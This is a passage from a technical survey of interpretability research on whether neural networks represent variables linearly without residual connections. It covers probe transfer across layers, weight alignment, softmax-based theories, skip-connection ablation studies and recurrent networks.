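A later MLP layer could make $y$ linearly readable. If $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, $\phi(x) + \phi(-x)$ is the absolute value of $x$, which is $y$, and the layer can write this sum to an empty coordinate. But this depends on the nonlinear function, and it would work equally well in a network without residual connections.

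Addition is not necessary for preserving a linear code either. Take a layer with no residual connection that replaces $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. If a probe with weights $w$ reads a variable from $h$, then the weights $w' = A^{-\top}w$ read it from $Ah$, because

$$w' \cdot Ah = w \cdot h.$$

In the toy network of the first section, the weights (0.4, 0.2) recovered the number of events. After three events, the activations were (6, 3) without an alarm and (5, 5) with one. If the layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that $(h_1, h_2)$ becomes $(-h_2, h_1)$, the activations become (−3, 6) and (−5, 5), and the weights (−0.2, 0.4) give 3 in both cases. The layer has overwritten its whole input, but every variable that was linearly readable before still is.

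Such a layer computes nothing new, and a network built only from such layers could learn only linear functions. The example therefore shows that a linear representation can persist without residual connections, but not that training would produce such a representation.

### Readable at every layer, or in the same direction at every layer

When applied to the rotated network's activations, the old probe's weights (0.4, 0.2) give 0 when there is no alarm and −1 when there is one, whatever the count. The direction that used to encode events now encodes the alarm, with its sign reversed.

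A variable can be linearly readable at every layer even if its direction changes from layer to layer. A probe or steering vector from one layer works at another only if the two layers share a coordinate frame, in which a given direction has the same meaning at both.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, warn that researchers often carry a direction from one layer to another unchanged just because both layers have the same number of dimensions. They also show that the correct conversion depends on what the direction is for. Under the map $h \mapsto Ah$, a vector $v$ added to the activations becomes $Av$, while a probe's weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. For example, suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate of the toy network. Each event then adds (4, 1) instead of (2, 1), and the probe weights change from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2), so each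 event still raises the reading by 1.

Some researchers estimate how to convert between layers' coordinates instead of assuming that the layers share them. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares activations at different layers of networks that judge whether statements follow from given facts. Before comparing two layers, it fits the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings one layer's activations as close as possible to the other's. The method assumes that a linear function can recover facts and provability from the activations at each layer, but not that the directions representing them stay the same across layers.

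Residual connections make layers more likely to represent variables along the same directions, but they don't guarantee it. In the Sudoku transformer, for example, probes trained on early layers failed on later ones.

### Do residual connections align neighbouring layers?

Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the shared frame through the networks' weights. Every weight matrix has an input direction that it amplifies most, called its leading right singular vector, $v_1$. For a network with $L$ layers, they measured how closely these directions agree between neighbours:

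$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\big|\cos\big(v_1^{(l)}, v_1^{(l+1)}\big)\big|.$$

A value of 1 means all the layers respond most strongly to the same direction. Random directions in 256 dimensions would give about 0.05.

They trained 16-layer networks with 256-dimensional activations to recognize handwritten digits. In the standard version, each layer computed $h_{l+1} = h_l + \phi(W_l h_l)$, where $\phi$ was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Other versions lacked the residual term $h_l$, replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, or had no activation function. The results are averages over three random seeds.

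| Residual connections | Activation function | Alignment | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ReLU | 0.96 | 97.6% |
| Yes | None | 0.26 | 90.9% |
| No | ReLU | 0.36 | 72.7% |
| No | GELU | 0.23 | 93.9% |
| No | None | 0.04 | 70.6% |

The two ReLU networks differ in accuracy, so the gap in alignment between them could partly reflect poor training. Poor training is less likely to explain the whole gap, because the GELU network learned the task much better than the ReLU network without residual connections, but its layers were even less aligned.

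Jeong and colleagues trace the effect to the error signals that train the network. With residual connections, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at one layer is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{l+1}}\Big(I + \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial h_l}\Big).$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the next layer's error signal back unchanged, so neighbouring layers receive similar corrections. In the standard network, the leading directions of the gradients had an alignment of 0.95 before the first update, when the alignment of the weights was only 0.04. The weights became aligned during training.

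Residual connections alone don't keep the layers' coordinates aligned. Without an activation function, each layer multiplies its input by $T_l = I + W_l$. For any invertible matrix $M$, changing $T_1$ to $MT_1$ and $T_2$ to $T_2M^{-1}$ leaves the product $T_2T_1$, and so the network's output, unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't prevent the layers from drifting into different coordinate frames. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating one layer's coordinates relative to the next usually changes the output, and training counteracts the rotation.

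Jeong and colleagues observed this in a network without an activation function, trained from very small initial weights. Alignment reached 0.99 after one pass through the data but fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth, by which time the layers' leading directions had turned by 83 to 90 degrees. In a follow-up run, they removed the part of every update that has no effect on the network's output. Alignment then stayed between 0.83 and 0.93, whereas without the removal it fell to 0.16 over the same period. These were single runs, but the intervention is good evidence that the drift causes the loss of alignment.

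The study measures the alignment of weights, which can be low even when variables are linearly represented. The network with residual connections but no activation function has an alignment of only 0.26. Yet by the second counterexample, any variable that a linear probe can read at its first layer remains perfectly readable at its last, as long as each matrix $I + W_l$ is invertible. High alignment also doesn't guarantee that a variable is linearly represented, since the direction that a layer amplifies most may be unrelated to that variable.

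Jeong and colleagues found traces of a shared frame in larger models too. In Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model, the matrices that read from the residual stream mostly have aligned input directions, with average alignments of 0.82 for attention queries, 0.77 for keys, and 0.80 and 0.61 for the two input matrices of the MLP layers. The exception is the value matrix, which extracts the information that attention moves and has an alignment of just 0.13. The matrices that write to the stream have aligned output directions, at 0.89 for attention and 0.70 for the MLP layers. The pattern also appears in ResNet-50, an image network, where the average was 0.59 for convolutions that read from the residual path, compared with 0.09 for those inside a block.

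They also removed components from a small transformer with 8 layers and 34 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Removing the activation function from the MLP layers raised perplexity only from 41.9 to 43.2, but removing the residual connections raised it to 1,700. In an earlier version of the experiment, training without normalization diverged.

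These runs show that training this design depends heavily on residual connections and normalization, at least with the settings used. But a model with a perplexity of 1,700 has barely learned its task, so these runs provide no evidence about linear codes.

### Nearly linear maps between layers

An earlier finding seemed to suggest that transformers are linear in a much stronger sense. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected the activations of many tokens at neighbouring layers of models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT. They tested how well a single matrix could turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. With $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ for the two sets of activations, centred and scaled to the same overall size, their score was

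$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|^2.$$

A score of 1 means that the map from one layer to the next is perfectly linear. The models scored about 0.99.

Much of this linearity can come from the residual connection, because what each layer adds is small compared with the stream it joins. If a layer's addition is one tenth the size of the resulting stream, a matrix that only rescales the old stream misses at most $0.1^2 = 0.01$ of the total squared size. The score is then at least 0.99, even if the layer's own computation is entirely nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues partly attribute the high scores to these small additions. When they subtracted each layer's input from its output, leaving only what the layer had added, the scores fell considerably.

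They did the subtraction on the activations of trained models, all of which had residual connections. Their abstract describes this as removing "the residual component", which is easy to mistake for an architectural ablation. The result shows that the layers' own contributions are less linear than the residual stream, but not what a transformer trained without residual connections would do.

A variable could also change form between layers despite a score of 0.99, because the score covers all the variation in the activations and a single variable may account for less than 1% of it. One of the paper's experiments suggests that linear maps between layers and linear representations of variables are separate properties. Razzhigaev and colleagues pretrained a 650-million-parameter model with an extra penalty that pushed the activations of neighbouring layers to point in similar directions. The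 layers' linearity score fell, but linear probes on a story-completion task became more accurate.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tried to predict how a small push at one layer changes the final activations, which bears directly on Hewitt's point about steering. They estimated directions for properties such as toxicity or positive sentiment separately at each layer. For each prompt, they held the other tokens' activations fixed and computed a linear approximation to how each layer responds to small changes at the last token. They then compressed these approximations to 32 dimensions and used them to predict how much a push at each layer would move the final reading.

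On held-out prompts, the predictions were close to the effects in the full model, and closer in larger models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, averaged across layers, was about 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. The effects of an additive edit can therefore be quite predictable, even though the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

Almost any smooth function is approximately linear for small enough changes to its input, so the more surprising result is that 32 dimensions are enough. But Nettasinghe and Joseph compute new matrices for every prompt and say they don't intend them as a global law, whereas a linear probe has to use the same weights for every input. Since all three models are transformers with residual connections, the study can't show whether the residual stream is responsible.

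### An explanation from the training objective

Linear codes may instead come from what language models are trained to do. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that they are "not specific to the choice of model architecture". Their explanation starts with the last step of a language model, which turns a context $x$ into a probability for each possible next token $y$:

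$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the final activation vector and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the token. The formula is called softmax. Training adjusts both vectors to minimize cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability.

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, so that

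$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big).$$

The same holds for "woman" and "man". Suppose a context leaves gender open, and the odds of female to male are the same for royalty as for everyone else. Then queen minus king and woman minus man must give the same result when multiplied by $f(x)$. If this is true in every such context, the two differences are identical in all the directions those contexts span, so gender has a single direction within their span.

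That argument needs the odds to match, which is a strong assumption. Jiang and colleagues give a second argument that relies on gradient descent. In a context that settles the gender, the token for the other gender should have probability zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the two tokens' vectors further apart. In a simplified version of the problem, the difference $\Delta$ between any such pair of tokens minimizes

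$$\exp(-\Delta\cdot f_1) + \exp(\Delta\cdot f_0),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are fixed vectors for contexts that settle the gender one way and the other. Gradient descent makes $\Delta$ grow without limit, but its direction settles on the one that best separates the two contexts. That direction depends only on $f_1$ and $f_0$, so it is the same for every pair. With suitable starting values, the same holds when the context vectors are trained too, and the difference between them lines up with $\Delta$.

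Jiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three to seven binary concepts. Their model had no layers and only looked up a learned vector for each context and each token. After training, the directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, both among contexts and among tokens. Linear representations therefore emerged without residual connections, attention, MLP layers or normalization. In LLaMA-2, the context and token vectors also aligned for matching concepts, but much less closely.

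This is strong evidence that linear representations don't always need a residual stream, but the theory assumes that the next token reveals the value of every concept, as "queen" reveals both royalty and gender. Most intermediate variables aren't revealed this way. For example, a single legal move in Othello doesn't reveal the board, so the theory doesn't explain why a network would represent the board linearly.

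Lee and colleagues raise the related objection that the proofs cover only the last layer, because the formula applies only to the vector immediately before the model's output. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues cite a study of properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy in a 28-layer model, where probing and steering worked best at layer 15. The nonlinear codes in their survey, however, come most often from the last layer. They list the mismatch as an open problem.

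Residual connections might extend the explanation to earlier layers. The final vector is a sum that includes the middle layers' outputs, so apart from normalization, those outputs reach the softmax through the same linear map as the last layer's. Training could therefore favour linear representations in those outputs too. But this is only a conjecture, and it wouldn't explain why the representations are often clearer in the middle layers than at the end.

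Another theory doesn't need softmax. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied networks that learn about objects with two binary properties, shape and colour. They compared the direction from circle to square for red objects with the same direction for blue objects, using the cosine similarity $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is low, a shape probe trained only on red objects makes more mistakes on blue ones.

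For a two-layer network with no activation function or residual connections, trained on squared error, they solved the whole course of learning exactly. The outcome depends on how strongly the data vary with the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they vary with shape alone. If this ratio is $\nu_x$ for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the training targets, then at the end of training

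$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Suppose $\nu_x = 1$, so the two shape directions are completely unrelated in the inputs, and $\nu_y = 0.04$. Then $\alpha$ is about 0.67. If the targets are instead separate labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y = 0$ and the directions become identical.

Yang and colleagues also extended the theory from a single layer before the output to deeper linear networks, where they found that depth brings the directions closer together. But the exact results need strong simplifications, including only two concepts and an output layer that is always optimal for the current activations. As in Jiang and colleagues' model, the concepts are also properties of the training targets, not intermediate steps that the network has to discover to reach an answer.

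In both theories, linear codes depend on the data, and there is some evidence for this in transformers. Merullo and colleagues, as described by Lee and colleagues, tested whether an affine map could turn GPT-J's and OLMo 7B's middle-layer representation of a subject, such as a country, into the final representation of a related object, such as its capital. This worked for pairs that often appear together in the training data, but not for rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between capitals and chief executives, even though the models had learned both relations well. The architecture was the same for both relations, so residual connections can't explain why only one was linear.

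## What happens to linear variables when residual connections are removed or weakened?

The theories at the end of the last section explain how some linear codes can arise without residual connections, but the variables in those theories are properties of the training targets. Evidence about intermediate variables requires training networks to compute a known one, both with and without residual connections. Such experiments are rare, and researchers more often remove residual connections and measure how well the network does its task, or how well a probe classifies images from its activations.

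### A variable that grows at every layer

Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, came closest to a direct test. They gave small transformers a starting node and a random graph of 50 nodes, some of them connected by one-way links. The network had to output a node that can be reached from the starting node by following at most three links. It can do this by tracking the set of nodes reached so far, an intermediate variable that grows at every layer.

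Every node $v$ has its own vector $u_v$ of length one, at right angles to all the others. When the set contains $k$ nodes, the ideal state of the network is

$$z^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{v\ \mathrm{reached}} u_v.$$

This represents the set linearly, since $u_v \cdot z^*$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$ for every node in the set and 0 for every other node.

Each layer extends the set of nodes by one step. Attention puts its weight on links that start at a node in the current set and returns the average of the vectors for the nodes where those links end. The residual connection then adds the old state, so the new state contains both old and new nodes. Without the residual connection, the new state would contain only attention's output.

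Suppose the set should now contain $k$ nodes, of which $m$ are new. If only the new nodes survive, the state is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{\mathrm{new}} u_v$, again with length one. Each of the $m$ nodes that it shares with the ideal state contributes $\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$ to the cosine similarity between the two, so

$$\cos = m \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}.$$

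If the network has reached four nodes and finds four more, then $m = 4$, $k = 8$ and the cosine is 0.71. The four old nodes have a reading of 0, just like nodes the network never reached.

Gu and Fu assume in their proof that attention saturates, dividing all its weight equally among the links to new nodes. They also assume that the MLP layer treats all nodes alike, so it can't restore the particular nodes that attention dropped. This symmetry assumption seems harmless, because every example uses a new random graph and the MLP layer has no other record of the old nodes.

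The assumption about attention is more doubtful. In the model as Gu and Fu define it, the weight on a link depends only on where the link starts, so links to old nodes receive as much weight as links to new ones. If the graph has no loops, a single step from a complete set would then lose only the starting node. But the losses build up over several steps, because attention returns only the starting node's neighbours, then only the neighbours of those, and so on. After each step the state contains just the newest nodes, so the formula still holds for a network that never had the residual connection.

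The old nodes are missing from the vector, not encoded nonlinearly, so a nonlinear probe would fail too. If the input included a link from every node to itself, attention could copy the old nodes forward along with the new ones, even without a residual connection.

Gu and Fu also trained networks with and without residual connections and normalization. The table gives the cosine between the trained network's state and the ideal state.

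| | With normalization | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| With residual connections | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Without residual connections | 0.27 | 0.75 |

Removing the residual connections lowered the cosine by 0.64 in the network with normalization, but only 0.12 in the network without it. The network with neither residual connections nor normalization still answered correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the full network.

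The formula accounts for only part of the fall to 0.27. In these graphs the set roughly doubles at each step, so losing the old nodes should leave a cosine of about 0.71. The network without normalization has a slightly higher value, which is not very surprising because the sets in individual graphs don't exactly double. In the network with normalization, the share of attention weight on the correct links, those to new nodes, also fell from at least 0.90 to at most 0.18. This looks like a training failure in addition to the loss that the formula describes.

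Each configuration used a single random seed. The paper labels the cosines as the first state in one place and the third in another, though 0.91 matches its other results for the first.

A more serious limitation is that the training loss directly rewarded the ideal state at each step. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can maintain a linear code that its designers chose, not whether it would develop one without that supervision. Even with residual connections, the last state's cosine was 0.69 when Gu and Fu supervised every state but only 0.37 when they supervised the last state alone.

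### Removing one skip connection at a time

Each transformer block has two residual (or skip) connections, one around attention and one around the MLP layer. In Gu and Fu's proof, only the connection around attention is missing. Babariya (2026) removed each connection separately in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* and showed that they matter to very different degrees.

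Babariya trained a 6-layer model with about 10 million parameters to predict the next character of Shakespeare, and a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters to predict the next token of web text. The table shows the validation loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next character or token a higher probability. One column measures loss per character and the other per token, so losses should only be compared within a column.

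| Skip connections kept | 10 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.499 | 4.577 |
| Around attention only | 1.580 | 6.037 |
| Around the MLP layer only | 3.350 | 7.569 |
| Neither | 3.356 | 7.584 |

The small model did only slightly worse without the skip connection around the MLP layer. Without the one around attention, it did about as badly as with no skip connections at all, with a loss of about 3.35. In a further experiment, Babariya kept the skip connection around attention but let each position attend only to itself, so the model could see just the current character. Its loss was 2.49, lower than that of the models without a skip connection around attention, even though those models could in principle see all the earlier characters.

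The larger model needed both residual connections. Removing the one around the MLP layer raised its loss by about 1.5, and the loss varied widely between seeds, from 5.66 to 6.51. All five of these runs still had a lower loss than any of the five runs without the connection around attention.

The order of the designs within one series of Babariya's runs is more reliable than the size of any gap, because results varied between implementations and runs. In the first implementation, removing either connection was as harmful as removing both. A second implementation showed the asymmetry, but a rerun on different hardware gave an average loss of 2.59 for the small model with only the attention skip, with large differences between seeds. A controlled series of eight seeds then gave 1.580, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The complete 124-million-parameter model had reached a loss of 3.26 in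 an earlier run, far better than the 4.58 in the table.

The study measures loss but doesn't test whether any variable is linearly represented. Based on its results, the most informative test would compare the full small model with the version that lacks the skip connection around its MLP layers. That version performs almost as well, so poor training would be unlikely to explain a difference in how the two models linearly represent variables.

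### Why attention depends on its skip connection

Without residual connections, attention replaces each token's vector with an average over several tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. Suppose there are two tokens, each attends equally to itself and any earlier token, and the attention matrices leave the vectors unchanged. Then $x_1$ stays the same, while $x_2$ becomes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The difference between them halves at every layer, so after 12 layers it is 1/4096 of its original size.

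With a skip connection, $x_1$ becomes $2x_1$ and $x_2$ becomes $1.5x_2 + 0.5x_1$. The difference between them grows by a factor of 1.5 while $x_1$ doubles, so the difference relative to $x_1$ shrinks by only a quarter per layer. After 12 layers, about 3% of this relative difference remains, over a hundred times as much as without the skip connection. This is an extreme case, because trained attention rarely weights all tokens equally.

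Researchers call it rank collapse when the tokens' vectors end up lying along very few independent directions. An intermediate variable that takes different values at different positions, such as a running count, can gradually disappear from the activations as the differences between positions shrink. Once it has, in practice no probe could recover it.

An MLP layer doesn't average tokens together, and it can learn to pass its input through at least approximately unchanged. This may be why the small model performed so well without that skip connection.

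### Language models without residual connections

Jeong and colleagues' small transformer barely learned to predict text without residual connections. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports the same problem, with the training loss stuck at around 7.5. Changing how attention works made such networks trainable. One method, explained in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023), starts training with attention close to the identity, so that each token attends mostly to itself. The modified networks still learned more slowly than ordinary transformers. For networks that lacked only the skip connection around attention, *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* recovered the lost speed by restricting how much training could change two of attention's matrices.

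An attention layer that starts near the identity initially passes each token's vector along, as a residual connection would. But training can later remove this path, whereas a residual connection is fixed in the architecture. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) proposes a more drastic change, forcing the matrix of attention weights to be orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the set of token vectors but can't collapse it onto fewer directions.

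Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, trained vision transformers without any residual connections by changing only the starting weights. Without these connections, a network is hard to train if a block's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes to the block's input affect its output, shrinks some directions far more than others. Their initialization avoids this, and the networks trained stably. On tasks such as labelling each part of an image, these networks did better than strong baselines with residual connections.

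That method struggles in networks deeper than about 12 layers, according to a follow-up that extended the approach to language models with 24. In that follow-up, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, combined three changes:

- They started the weight matrices as scaled orthogonal matrices.
- They used an optimizer called KL Shampoo, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and so helps to keep it close to orthogonal.
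- They adjusted how sharply attention focuses at each depth.

After training on about 13 billion tokens, the model without residual connections averaged 43.5% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for a model with residual connections and the same optimizer. Random guessing would average about 35%, so the improvement over guessing was about a sixth smaller for the model without residual connections.

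The follow-up also found that a few activations became extremely large in models with residual connections, while activations in models without them stayed close to a normal distribution throughout training. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this difference to how each layer mixes its inputs. A dense matrix makes every output coordinate a weighted sum of many inputs, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. A residual connection instead copies each coordinate forward, so an unusually large value can persist from layer to layer.

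This difference provides little evidence about linear codes, because rotating the activations could change it without affecting what a linear probe can read. The result suggests that residual connections affect how closely a network's directions line up with single coordinates.

The study measured the accuracy and activation distribution of these 24-layer models, but not whether they represent intermediate variables linearly. They are good candidates for testing this because they learned their task nearly as well as the models with residual connections.

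### Image features with weaker shortcuts

In vision, researchers have used linear probes on networks with weakened or missing residual connections, and the probes usually did better than before. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, studied masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing the hidden parts of an image. They multiplied the residual path at layer $l$ of $L$ by a factor that shrinks with depth:

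$$x_{l+1} = \alpha_l x_l + f_l(x_l), \qquad \alpha_l = 1 - (1 - \alpha_{\min})\frac{l}{L}.$$

With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.6$ and 12 layers, the factors fall from 0.97 to 0.6, and their product is about 0.047. Each layer has two residual connections, so the input reaches the end of the residual path at about $0.047^2$, or 0.2%, of its original strength, whereas ordinary residual connections would carry it at full strength.

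Weakening the residual connections raised the accuracy of a linear probe trained to identify the object in ImageNet photographs from 67.8% to 72.7%. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the images with the most similar activations, rose much more, from 27.4% to 63.9%. A linear probe can ignore directions that are irrelevant to the label, but distances between activations depend on all directions. Most of the class information was therefore already linearly readable with ordinary residual connections, and weakening them seems mainly to have reduced other variation, such as fine visual detail.

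Zhang and colleagues added separate connections from the encoder, which produces the representation, to the decoder, which reconstructs the image, because the network still needed a way to carry detail to its output. Without these connections, probe accuracy on a smaller set of 100 classes fell from 83.6% to 61.5%. Training also became unstable when they weakened the residual path to an $\alpha_{\min}$ of 0.4 or below.

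Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, went further and removed the residual connections from the encoder of a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise from them. The decoder received the sum of all the encoder blocks' outputs, but each encoder block received only the output of the block before it. The table compares their encoder with three versions that kept residual connections. Object discovery is the share of images in which a method based on similarities between image patches correctly locates the main object.

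| Encoder | Blocks | Linear probe for class | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | 20 | 59.6% | 42.5% |
| Residual connections | 12 | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| Residual connections, new initialization and summed output | 20 | 60.4% | 42.1% |
| No residual connections, new initialization and summed output | 12 | 60.9% | 58.4% |

Comparing against the third row separates the effect of residual connections from the effects of the other changes. The new initialization and summed output account for most of the small improvement in the linear probe, but none of the improvement in object discovery. As with the masked autoencoders, the residual connections affected the similarities between vectors more than whether a linear probe could predict the class. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder without residual connections also had fewer blocks.

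Results were more mixed for linear probes that labelled individual parts of an image. Their score rose from 50.5 to 57.0 on one dataset, but by a point or less on two others. In a larger version of the model, the score on one of those two datasets fell slightly.

The best layer for reading the class in the smaller model was the eighth block. By then the activations had passed through eight attention layers and eight MLP layers with no residual connections. A trained network can therefore represent at least some variables linearly without a residual stream.

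Finding an image's class along a direction in a network trained to reconstruct pixels or remove noise doesn't show that the network would represent an intermediate variable, such as a running count or a set of reached nodes, in the same form. The class is a property of the whole image that researchers chose for their test. It may be useful for reconstruction or denoising, but neither task has a known solution that computes it along the way. Tracking an Othello game, by contrast, requires computing the state of the board.

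### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections change the residual stream in another way, by replacing it with several parallel streams that the network learns to mix. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a language model with 781 million parameters and four streams. If $X_l$ is a matrix with one row per stream, each layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = H_{\mathrm{res}} X_l + H_{\mathrm{post}}^{\top}\, f_l\big(H_{\mathrm{pre}} X_l\big).$$

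$H_{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into the layer's input vector, $H_{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams. In this version of the design, the entries of $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ are never negative, and every row and column sums to one.

Because of the constraint on columns, mixing never changes the sum of the streams, even if the mixing weights differ from one input to the next. A variable that a probe can read from the sum therefore stays readable in the same direction until a layer writes something that interferes with it, much as in an ordinary residual stream. Suppose a probe reads 3 from one stream and 1 from another, and $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ gives each stream 70% of its old value plus 30% of the other's. The readings become 2.4 and 1.6, which still add up to 4. But their difference shrinks from 2 to 0.8, so a variable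 stored in the difference between the streams would gradually fade.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the streams carry the same information by setting two of them to zero and then restoring one. They measured how much restoring it reversed the change in the model's next-token predictions, averaged over layers. For the first and third streams, restoring either one reversed 75% to 81% of the change, so each can largely replace the other. The second and fourth were less interchangeable, since restoring the fourth reversed 82% of the change but restoring the second reversed only 67%. They found no pair in which the model needed both streams.

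This redundancy would complicate any test of a linear variable, since an experimenter would need to probe and edit all four streams together. Peng and colleagues didn't probe for intermediate variables. They deleted streams only after training, so their results can't show what a model would learn with fewer streams or none.

### Can an MLP layer absorb its own skip connection?

If an MLP layer could always do the work of its skip connection, removing the connection might make the network harder to train, but wouldn't change which functions it can compute. The first section showed that an MLP layer with enough neurons can copy its input while computing something else. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) asks whether a block that computes $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ can be replaced by an MLP layer with the same number of neurons and no skip connection that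 computes exactly the same function.

With one input and one neuron, a block with a skip connection can sometimes be replaced by a single neuron without one. Let $\phi$ be ReLU. The block $x - \phi(x)$ gives 0 for positive inputs and $x$ for negative ones, which is the same as $-\phi(-x)$, so a single neuron can replace it. The block $x - 0.5\,\phi(x)$ has a slope of 0.5 for positive inputs and 1 for negative ones. A single ReLU neuron with no constant term can't reproduce this because it is flat on one side of zero, but two neurons can, as $0.5\,\phi(x) - \phi(-x)$.

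The general argument splits ReLU into two parts, $\phi(z) = |z|/2 + z/2$. Reversing the sign of a neuron's input weights leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the second, so it changes the layer's output by a linear function of the input. To absorb the skip connection, the changes from all the reversed neurons must add up to exactly $x$. If $S$ is the set of reversed neurons, this requires

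$$W_2^{(S)} W_1^{(S)} = -I,$$

where $W_1^{(S)}$ and $W_2^{(S)}$ are the input and output weights of those neurons and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, the product of the weights is −1 for the first block and −0.5 for the second, so only the first meets the condition.

For activation vectors with $d$ entries, the condition consists of $d^2$ separate equations, or about 590,000 when $d = 768$. Some weights satisfy them all, but randomly drawn weights do so with probability zero. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, had already solved the problem for ReLU, and the later paper proves the same condition for GELU, which many language models use.

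Adding $d$ neurons to the layer is generally enough to absorb the skip connection. An MLP layer in a transformer typically has about $4d$ neurons, so it would need to be about a quarter wider.

Many recent language models instead use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of the input together. For the common versions of this design, Mijoski and Karbevski proved that no number of extra neurons lets the layer match the skip connection for all inputs. This is because, near zero, halving the input reduces the layer's output to about a quarter or less but only halves the skip connection's contribution. The proof also covers stacks of these layers.

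All of these results assume layers without constant terms and blocks without normalization. Normalization makes it even harder to absorb the skip connection exactly, because an MLP layer after RMSNorm must give the same output for $x$ and $2x$, while a block with a skip connection gives different outputs.

Removing a skip connection therefore usually changes which functions a block of the same width can compute exactly. But Mijoski and Karbevski point out that two blocks can compute different functions and still approximate each other as closely as desired. Representing a variable linearly may also require much less than a perfect copy of the input. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or 2 depending on a yes-or-no variable, and a gated neuron without a skip connection squares it. The values become 1 and 4, and an affine function can still recover the variable exactly. If the coordinate is instead a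 count of 1, 2 or 3, squaring gives 1, 4 and 9, and no affine function of the squared coordinate recovers the count exactly.

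## Do recurrent networks without residual connections represent variables linearly?

Recurrent networks provide more evidence about intermediate variables than transformers without residual connections. They read a sequence one step at a time, so they have to carry any running quantity forward in their activations. Many also have no residual connections between layers.

### How a recurrent network updates its memory

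A recurrent network keeps a vector called the hidden state, $h_t$, and updates it at every token. In the plain version,

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned, and tanh squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1. An output layer reads $h_t$ to make a prediction.

A residual stream runs through the layers at one token position, while a recurrent network's hidden state runs along the sequence and is updated with the same weights at every step. The plain recurrent network also computes a new hidden state at each step instead of adding to the old one, so old information survives only if $U$ carries it over. The network can learn such a $U$, since tanh barely changes small numbers (tanh 0.1 is about 0.0997).

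The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, makes it much easier to keep old information:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r),$$

$$u_t = \tanh\big(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h\big),$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

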